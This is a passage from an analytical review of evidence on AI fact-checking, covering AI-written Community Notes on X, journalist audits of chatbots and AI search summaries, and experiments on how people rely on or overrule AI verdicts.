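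The system worked in the sense that raters never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulating its coverage. Readers who saw only the screenshot could not easily tell that the note was an unapproved draft, and the Community Notes format made the false claim look fact-checked.

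The AI writer, whose pseudonym is Zesty Walnut Grackle, later posted a correction with a screenshot of its own mistake. Mantzarlis reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) that by 18 November it was the most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. CJR found other errors in AI drafts. One draft about an event in September 2025 said Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, and another called him a private citizen. Raters blocked both. These cases show that AI writers make basic factual mistakes, here probably because of outdated training data, but not how often they make them. Nobody collected human drafts with similar errors for comparison.

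### Helpful is not the same as true

The figures that favour AI writers come from people who judged whether a note was helpful, except for the professional ratings of the sites the notes cited. Allen and colleagues found that balanced crowds can come close to professional judgments of accuracy, but their raters were asked how accurate an article was. A rater on X can call a note helpful because it is clear, polite and full of links, without opening any of them.

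AI writers have a strong incentive to please raters because the number of notes they can write each day depends on raters' approval. X's team also trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful. Such training would reward accuracy if raters notice errors, and otherwise a style that looks accurate. To test whether style explained their result, Li and Bakker adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone. The AI advantage fell only from 10.4 points to 8.8, so these features don't explain most of it. Subtler features, such as wording that sounds balanced, still might.

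Raters can also mark a note as incorrect. They did so in 24.0% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes and 22.6% of those of human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI notes had fewer unfavourable ratings, so raters probably marked them as incorrect slightly less often overall. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing accuracy, and it depends on volunteers noticing errors.

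Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to a note's quality. CJR's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine that was rated "helpful" within about three hours. The poster then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and it lost that status within about a day. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that the algorithm is highly sensitive to raters who mark down notes that clash with their politics. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that, after adjusting for ideology, the algorithm gives all raters equal influence over a note's score, however careful they are. Truth discovery algorithms weight sources by their accuracy, but Community Notes has no record of which raters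 turned out to be right.

### Volunteers and professionals

The human writers in these studies are unpaid, and most write little. About 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and the most productive 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful ones, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. Outperforming the average volunteer is therefore a weak test. Li and Bakker's AI writer, which used a pair of inexpensive 2025 models, had a larger share of its notes published than 84.7% of human writers. It beat 78.4% of those who had written at least 30 notes, so about one in five experienced volunteers did better.

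None of these comparisons included professional fact-checkers. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 of them, whose organisations work in 41 countries. Many already used AI for tasks such as transcription and finding earlier fact-checks, and they thought it could help to write notes faster. They worried about invented sources, bias, and models that misunderstand local politics and language. One said that "AI alone should not decide what is true or false". The fact-checkers preferred that volunteers and AI handle simple claims, such as old photographs presented as new, while professionals investigate contested or dangerous ones.

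These interviews took place between May and September 2025, mostly before any AI notes had appeared on X, so the fact-checkers were predicting from experience with other tools. They also have a stake in the question, because Meta has dropped professional fact-checking in the United States in favour of a system like X's. Their worry about local knowledge fits Li and Bakker's finding that the AI writer misread jokes, but their worry about invented sources fits less well, since raters complained less about the AI's sources than about the volunteers'.

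AI writers also depend on professionals for material. R Street found that they often cited Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, PolitiFact and the news agency AFP's fact-checking service. In Li and Bakker's sample, 3.9% of AI notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. An AI writer that summarises a professional fact-check has shown good judgment about whom to believe, but the professional did the investigation. If platforms stop paying for that work, AI writers will have less of it to draw on.

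### The missing accuracy check

Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which experts checked human-written notes about Covid-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. The study predates AI note writers and covers a subject with unusually good evidence.

Most tests of AI notes have used some other standard. In *GitSearch* (2026), a language model compares each AI note with a human note that raters had found helpful, and scores how well the facts match. An AI note that corrected a mistake in the human one would lose points. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) describes a better procedure for health notes, in which another language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether a note distorts its sources before judging whether it is helpful. Miller and colleagues mention one AI system whose notes experts evaluated, though not on a live platform. None of the research that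 they or Li and Bakker discuss had experts check AI notes that were live on X.

A straightforward way to run such a study would be to take AI and human notes on the same posts, hide who wrote them, and have professional fact-checkers verify each one. Researchers would need to include drafts that the public never saw, since the No Kings note was one. If 97% of human notes and 94% of AI notes were accurate, it would take about 750 notes of each kind to detect the difference reliably. At an hour per note, the middle of the range that R Street assumes for a fact-check, checking them all would take about 1,500 hours.

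## Audits of public chatbots and AI search

Most people who ask an AI system what to believe use a public product, such as ChatGPT or the summary at the top of a Google results page. Researchers audit these products by typing in questions as a user would and scoring the answers. They have less control than researchers who plant one false document among true ones, because they cannot choose which pages the product finds and often cannot tell which model wrote the answer. But they test the whole product, including its search engine, and any false pages it finds are real attempts to deceive.

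### Questions built on propaganda

In August 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported a test that the American public broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery. Russia had shelled it, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot rejected the premise, and Gemini's answer traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

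The chatbots debunked the false narratives about three quarters of the time and left them unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers, or 6.7%. Nearly a fifth of the answers must have fallen in between. NPR counted a search engine as failing when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information, which happened 18 times out of 120, or 15%. This rule is generous to the search engines, because a page with nine false links and one true one passes even though the reader still has to pick the true one. The chatbots still failed less often, but all six got the same 30 questions, so two hard questions could account for all 12 failures.

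NPR collected 62 of the AI summaries that appear above search results. Most debunked the narrative, but they failed more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and was mostly right, whereas Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those. DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing accounts for much of the poor result, so the combined failure rate overstates how often Google's summaries failed.

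Google objected that many of the answers NPR counted as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. The second objection is a fair reason not to read 6.7% or 15% as the share of everyday answers that are wrong. But false stories are most likely to surface on rare questions, because of the data voids that Aslett and colleagues described.

A bigger weakness is that every question had a false premise, so a chatbot that answered "that is false" to everything would have got a perfect score. To tell whether chatbots were recognising false claims or just doubting anything that favours Moscow, Beijing or Tehran, NPR would have needed to include some true stories that sound like propaganda, such as a real Ukrainian strike that Russian media had publicised.

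Some of the mistakes were about who had published a claim. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never run it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding. In a separate audit of claims about Taiwan, NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot had cited a site called AmigoNews.net for the false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president. Viginum, the French government's watchdog for foreign interference, had identified AmigoNews.net as part of a network of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees. Looking up the site before reading the article, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers do, would have helped here.

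### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own checks. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, including an answer that treated an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair window as real. Some errors disappeared within days of Full Fact's article on the claim or image, and the corrected answers often cited it, but others persisted. The 39 errors are a count, not a rate, so they can't be compared with the percentages from other audits.

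Other research suggests that fact-checks help models reject false narratives. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues studied how models handled false narratives with little credible coverage. The models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Part of that gap may come from selection, since fact-checkers tend to choose well-known claims that can be disproved, which would be easier for a model anyway.

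If corrections cause even half the gap, this kind of audit partly measures how quickly professional work reaches the chatbots, and chatbots are most likely to be wrong in the days when readers have no other source to check.

Full Fact's other project, the Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, tests whether chatbots' answers stay the same from day to day. According to its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that five models were tested. The 22 questions in the first phase ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff wrote benchmark answers and marked each response by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic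 responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses, which had little to do with propaganda, were that chatbots presented old figures or policies as current and that several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases the answer itself changed, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

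Rating outlets would not prevent most of these errors, because the systems failed to judge whether a good source applied to the question. A government page from two years ago comes from an excellent source but may be out of date, and a page about Scottish rules from an equally good source may not apply to someone in Cardiff.

Daily repetition also shows that a single round of questions establishes little. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Its daily score on 22 questions would typically vary by about 6 percentage points, and two identical chatbots tested once would typically differ by about 9. Ten weeks of repetition removes most of that noise, but it does not make the questions more representative, because the 7,700 answers from five models would still cover the same 22 subjects.

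### Attributing the news

The largest audit by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

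In their full report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and sourcing was the biggest single cause. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the other assistants. Library Learning Space attributes this largely to Gemini's sourcing.

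Many headlines about the study used the 45% figure, which is easy to mistake for a factual error rate, but four answers in five had no major factual error. The problem categories must overlap a good deal. If sourcing problems and factual errors occurred independently, those two alone would affect 1 − 0.69 × 0.80 = 45% of answers, and no answer could have had only a problem with context or opinion.

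The sourcing problems the EBU counted were missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. An assistant can take a fact from a sound report and credit it to the wrong newspaper, so the 31% is a poor measure of how well the assistants choose which sources to trust. Wrong attributions still matter because a reader who wants to check an answer starts with the source it names, and a wrong name sends them to a page that doesn't contain the claim. Abu-Fadel cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who similarly found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about 11% of the factual claims, though those claims may still be true.

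The BBC published an earlier version of the study in February 2025. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that version to 37% in the later one. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would be useful because the companies have since replaced the underlying models.

### Why the scores disagree

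In February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's news over two weeks, in six regions and languages. Many of the chatbots got more than 90% right, according to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, published by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The EBU, by contrast, found significant issues in 45% of answers. Chatbots' improvement between the two studies probably explains some of the gap, but the tasks also differ. On a multiple-choice question, the chatbot only has to recognise the right answer, while the EBU's journalists read a whole written answer and could mark it down for a missing attribution.

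Accuracy in the Stanford test fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. This seems to conflict with NPR's finding that chatbots usually rejected false premises. The most likely explanation is that NPR's false narratives were well known and often months old, so debunks already existed, whereas nobody would have debunked a small error in a question about that morning's news.

Two audits of voting information published just before the US midterm elections in November 2026 also appear to give very different error rates. One, by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, covered seven products. It found that 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's reporting, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info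 and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the other, a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%.

The 13.9% is an average over seven products, though, and the 48% is a maximum. A fairer comparison with the 48% is the rate for Claude, the worst product in the first audit, which gave wrong or outdated information one time in three. A voter guide also contains many facts. If a product gets each fact wrong 5% of the time, about 40% of ten-fact guides will contain an error.

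The choice of questions changes chatbots' rankings as well as their scores. According to The Independent, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health and consumer rights, and its own experts scored the answers. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* ranked Perplexity first and ChatGPT second from last. Perplexity had ranked second from last in an audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard (2025), with false claims in 47% of its answers, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

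| Audit | Subject | Did relatively well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims in the news | Claude, Gemini | Inflection, Perplexity |
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | News questions | ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity | Gemini |
| Which? | Consumer questions | Perplexity | Meta AI, ChatGPT |
| Dewey Square Group, 2026 | Voting logistics | Google's three products, Perplexity | Claude, Copilot |

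The good results in the last row are an inference. If all seven products got equal numbers of questions, the four that Bot Mutiny gives no rate for must have averaged about 7% errors. Claude and Gemini each have both good and bad results in the table. This is partly because the models changed between audits, but a product that is good at rejecting rumours can still be bad at finding the current registration deadline in Michigan.

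Audit results also depend on scoring rules, especially for refusals. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts answers into debunks, non-responses and misinformation, and counts an answer that repeats a false claim with a caveat as misinformation. The average share of misinformation nearly doubled from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Axios notes that in 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. For example, a chatbot that declines half the questions and answers 18% of all questions falsely is wrong on 36% of those it answers. If it later answers everything and is wrong 35% of the time, its misinformation score nearly doubles, although its answers are no less reliable. Refusing still helped some users, since no answer is better than a false one.

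Web search also has a large effect on chatbots' accuracy. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Step-by-step reasoning added 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but unevenly. The newspaper Les Echos found that the assistant from the French company Mistral repeated falsehoods about France and the Macrons 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral attributed the problem to the difference between versions of the assistant that can search and versions that can't (Euronews, 2025).

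The language of a question affects which pages a chatbot finds, even with search on. NewsGuard's audit of claims about Taiwan found chatbots repeating pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, answers can also change with a user's subscription tier, location and earlier conversations, and with the companies' updates. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few corrections exist, while some of the narratives in the NPR test were eight months old. This difference in timing could explain part of the gap between NewsGuard's 35% in 2025 and NPR's 6.7%.

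### Who is doing the scoring

In nearly all of these audits, the organisation's own staff decide what counts as a failure. Allen and colleagues found that professional fact-checkers often disagree even about whether an article is accurate, so deciding whether a flaw in a chatbot's answer is "significant" must involve a good deal of judgment. In the EBU study, the BBC found significant issues in 37% of the answers it assessed, while DW found them in 53% of the answers to its questions. Their journalists may have differed in strictness, but the two broadcasters may also have asked questions of different difficulty, or in languages that the assistants handle differently.

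The auditors also have a stake in the results. NewsGuard sells its ratings and data, and a chatbot company with a bad score could become a customer. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences. Library Learning Space cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of people who get news online used AI assistants for it, and 15% of those under 25. The EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism, and alarming figures would help their case. Full Fact argues that AI companies need independent auditors and offers to be one. The companies that dispute the findings, as Google did with NPR's, have the most obvious stake.

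These interests are more likely to affect which questions an auditor asks, and how strictly it marks the answers, than to make it invent scores. So findings that go against an auditor's interest deserve extra weight. NPR is a broadcaster and took part in the EBU study, yet it reported that chatbots handled propaganda better than search engines. The BBC reported that assistants had improved on its own questions. I would trust those two results more than any of the headline failure rates. Publishing the questions and the model answers, as Full Fact does in an appendix, lets outsiders judge whether the marking was fair.

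### Missing readers

These scores don't show whether chatbots judge sources better than people do, because the audits did not have people answer the same questions. NPR's search results come closest to a human comparison. On 15% of the result pages, all the relevant links were false, so a reader who used only the first page could have found the truth at most 85% of the time, even with perfect judgment. Such a reader might have beaten the chatbots, which debunked about 75% of the narratives, but real readers are far from perfect, and searching can mislead them.

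Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that if three quarters of students got such questions right with a search engine, "you would be ecstatic". The students who learned lateral reading in Brodsky and colleagues' trial scored far lower than that, though the trial used different questions and marking. Caulfield often starts with a chatbot when a subject is outside his expertise, partly because it can find debunks in languages he would not have searched in, which would be hard for a person working alone.

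A direct comparison would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give the 30 questions, along with some about true stories, to volunteers with a search engine and to professional fact-checkers, and have someone score all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The volunteers would need to start within days of a false story appearing, because the question becomes much easier once a fact-check is online.

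## Experiments and surveys on people who rely on AI checks

An accurate chatbot improves its users' judgment only if they believe it when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. To test this, researchers ask people to judge headlines or answer questions with an AI system's advice. They then compare their answers with those of people who had no advice, or with the same people's earlier answers.

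### A fact-checker that didn't help

The best-known early experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political news stories, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each story, and others whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people to see no fact-checks, human-written fact-checks, ChatGPT's fact-checks, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check. The table gives the change in discernment, in percentage points, compared with no fact-checks. Discernment is how much more often people believed, or were willing to share, true stories than false ones.

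| Fact-checks | Discernment in belief | Discernment in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's, always shown | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.4 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT's, behind a button | −0.3 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Written by humans | +18.1 | +9.0 |

ChatGPT was good at spotting false stories, labelling 18 of the 20 false and giving no firm verdict on the other two. But it labelled only three of the 20 true stories true, called four false and gave no firm verdict on the remaining 13. The human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true stories, by 15.6 points, and ChatGPT could do little to help in that way.

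It also did harm in some cases. Belief in the four true stories that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false stories for which its answer was uncertain rose by 9.1. ChatGPT often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information about the event, and some readers may have taken "possible" as mild support. The rise was measured on only two stories, though, so it may partly reflect features of those stories.

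### Better chatbots, stronger effects

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, ran a similar test with GPT-5.1 and live web search. Their 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and then rated it again. They built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one by restricting the outlets each could cite and telling it which ideology to reflect. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

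The chatbots correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, depending on the chatbot and the experiment. The table shows how people's trust changed.

| Headline and verdict | Both chatbots (412 people) | Chosen chatbot (293 people) |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

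When a headline was true, the chatbots' verdicts changed people's trust in it by about the same amount whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People resisted wrong verdicts on false headlines somewhat more. The benefit therefore came mostly from the chatbots' accuracy. If a right verdict raises trust in a true headline by 0.93 points and a wrong one lowers it by 0.96, a chatbot that judges 88% of true headlines correctly would raise average trust in them by about 0.7 points (0.88 × 0.93 − 0.12 × 0.96). A chatbot that was right half the time would have almost no effect on average. Accuracy probably explains most of the difference from ChatGPT 3.5, which seldom recognised a true story.

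The conditions favoured the chatbots, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible, so they could often look up a published answer. Nobody rated the headlines a second time without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may have come from participants seeing a headline twice or guessing what the researchers expected.

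People mostly moved towards a chatbot's verdicts even when they saw it as politically distant. However, a distant chatbot did less to raise their trust in true headlines that were unwelcome to their own side. When people could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, so people who choose a chatbot that shares their politics can end up with a less accurate one.

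*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more often Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more often Democrats. When both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other called it false 13.6% of the time, so at least one was wrong in those cases.

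Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier research. However, reactions to Grok split along party lines when people knew Grok had written the check. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok on X agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity on X agreed with them 57.7% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. The versions of Grok that programmers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly below the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

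Older experiments suggest that the effect of AI fact-checks also depends on the audience's politics. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments in the United States and Britain, run during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about equally to both and often gave more weight to the outlet's reputation.

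### When to overrule the machine

Accepting a wrong verdict is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. A person can do both. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for how accurate a person with an AI adviser will be:

accuracy = H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − f) + (1 − H) × A × h.

H is the person's accuracy without the AI, and A is the AI's accuracy. When the two disagree, the person adopts a share h of the AI's correct verdicts and a share f of its wrong ones. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently and that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them.

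Suppose a person is right on 70% of true-or-false questions, an AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 63% of questions and both are wrong on 3%. Only the AI is right on 27%, and only the person is right on 7%. The person's final accuracy depends on which answer they choose on the 34% of questions where the two disagree.

| What the person does when the AI disagrees | Accuracy |
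|---|---|
| Rejects its good verdicts and accepts its bad ones | 63% |
| Ignores it | 70% |
| Accepts 34% of its good verdicts and 20% of its bad ones | 78% |
| Always accepts its verdict | 90% |
| Accepts only its good verdicts | 97% |

So an AI that is right 90% of the time can leave its user worse off than having no AI. The middle row uses the rates found by Berger and colleagues, who combined ten datasets covering more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and judging the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The AI systems were right 77% of the time on average.

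In those data, people disagreed with a correct AI in 21% of cases and with a wrong one in 13%. Accepting every verdict would have settled about 62% of the disagreements correctly, but the participants settled only about 52% correctly. In these disagreements, they rejected 80% of the AI's wrong verdicts but also 66% of its correct ones, so most of their errors came from rejecting correct verdicts.

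Overruling the AI improves accuracy only if a person is much more likely to reject a wrong verdict than a right one. In the 70% and 90% example, the ratio has to be at least about 3.9 to do better than accepting every verdict. The participants' ratio was 1.2. The required ratio rises as the AI improves, reaching about 42 if the AI is right 99% of the time. An expert who knows exactly where a system tends to fail might reach that ratio on some questions, but a casual user almost certainly could not.

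Berger and colleagues propose removing this decision. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person, who doesn't see the AI's verdict, breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which is expensive for a newsroom and impractical for somebody reading alone. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, because people tend to find the same cases difficult.

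*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) tested an AI checker on a task closer to everyday reading. Its 22 participants checked claims in articles based on data, and most of them started with the AI tool. The researchers compared 79 of their verdicts with the tool's. On accurate claims, the tool was right 44 times out of 45 and the participants 42 times. On misleading claims, the tool was right 12 times out of 29 and the participants 15 times. Most of the wrong verdicts called a misleading claim accurate. Overall, the participants did slightly better than the tool.

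### How many people use chatbots, and who checks them

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). About half use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information, but only 13% use them for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, so these summaries reach some people who don't use chatbots.

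In a 2025 survey, Pew Research Center found that 9% got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. The total of 25% is higher than the 13% in 2026, but this doesn't mean that use fell, because the 2025 question offered "rarely" as an answer, and many people who chose it would probably not list news among the things they use a chatbot for. Pew also found that, among people who got news from chatbots, 24% thought it was easy to tell what was true, and about half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

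According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, 1% of Americans told Pew in 2025 that they turn first to a chatbot when news breaks, compared with 36% for their preferred news organisation and 28% for a search engine. People may be wise to look elsewhere first. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), Cameron Martel, who studies fact-checking at Johns Hopkins University, says that AI is very helpful with well-debunked myths but more limited during breaking news.

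People don't reliably report whether they check a chatbot's answers, so experiments that record their checking are more useful. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. The chatbot, built on GPT-4.1, was set to answer three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could question it further, press a button for a web search or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

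Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. People who generally trusted chatbots checked less, got more questions right when the chatbot was right, and got fewer right when it was wrong. Those who thought a question too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, even when it was correct. DeVerna and colleagues saw a similar split among people who had to press a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, with about half opening nearly all of them and the other half opening few. Whether people check seems to depend mostly on habit and little on the answer they are given.

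People who checked with another AI tool were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. The web pages may not have helped because Yazan and colleagues had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot's answer was a species of mosquito. A quick search could easily lead people back to the same mistake, much as it did for people who looked up false news stories in Aslett and colleagues' experiments.

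A chatbot that is wrong half the time is far worse than the products people use, and participants could not have known its error rate in advance. The people who never checked would have done quite well with a chatbot that was right nine times in ten.

### Friendly chatbots and explained verdicts

In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, reported in *Chat but Verify*, 477 people thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant, which answered their question with false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the same misinformation more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The conversational style made them less inclined to think of it as a machine that lacks human intuition and judgment.

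The researchers also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some saw no such option, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, and some could choose whether to click one. The icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. People who choose to click may be more suspicious to begin with, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is. Because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether verification also helps people believe a correct answer.

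The experiment by Yazan and colleagues included correct answers as well as wrong ones. Half of the participants used a warm chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral one. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. It raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much, though that result just missed statistical significance. A friendly tone therefore seems to make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. If the chatbot is usually right, this could raise its users' average accuracy while leaving them more exposed to its worst mistakes.

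In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust a verdict. They showed 291 American adults social media posts that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had marked as false. The label cited contradicting evidence, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason. People trusted the AI and the humans about equally. They saw the AI as objective and precise but also as lacking human judgment, and the effects of these two beliefs on trust cancelled out. Because about 145 people saw labels from each source, the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

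Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* also found that participants preferred any explanation to none. They considered AI better at spotting telltale wording and humans better at comparing evidence from several sources. That belief is a poor guide to current systems. Li and Bakker's AI writer on X, for instance, did better with sources than with jokes. People who hold this belief will overrule AI in the wrong cases.

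Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets, four of which included versions where the AI explained its verdicts. These explanations did not consistently make people better at telling the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

Telling readers that an AI wrote something has little effect on whether they believe it. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, labelled news articles and social media posts as written by AI or by a human. Participants found the two about equally credible, apart from a slight preference for posts with the human label, and relied on similar cues to judge both. Their earlier attitudes to AI made no difference. *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News* varied who had actually written headlines about the war in Ukraine, and found only minimal differences across 27 European countries between belief in AI-written and human-written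 ones.

### Do people lose the skill?

People who leave checking to a chatbot get less practice at it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain, with sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which tried to change their minds if they were wrong, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

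Participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they used the chatbot. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone, was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. Over the same period, the rate at which participants agreed with the chatbot, measured by counting key phrases, rose from 23% to 28.5%.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help degrades people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. Their study can't establish this because it had no comparison group that judged the same items without ever using the chatbot. People may have become bored or careless by the third session, or the later fake items may have been harder to spot. More than a third of the original 105 participants dropped out or failed attention checks. The sessions were two weeks apart, and a handful of conversations in a month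 seems too few to destroy a skill. The results are better evidence that being corrected by a chatbot doesn't teach people to spot later fakes.

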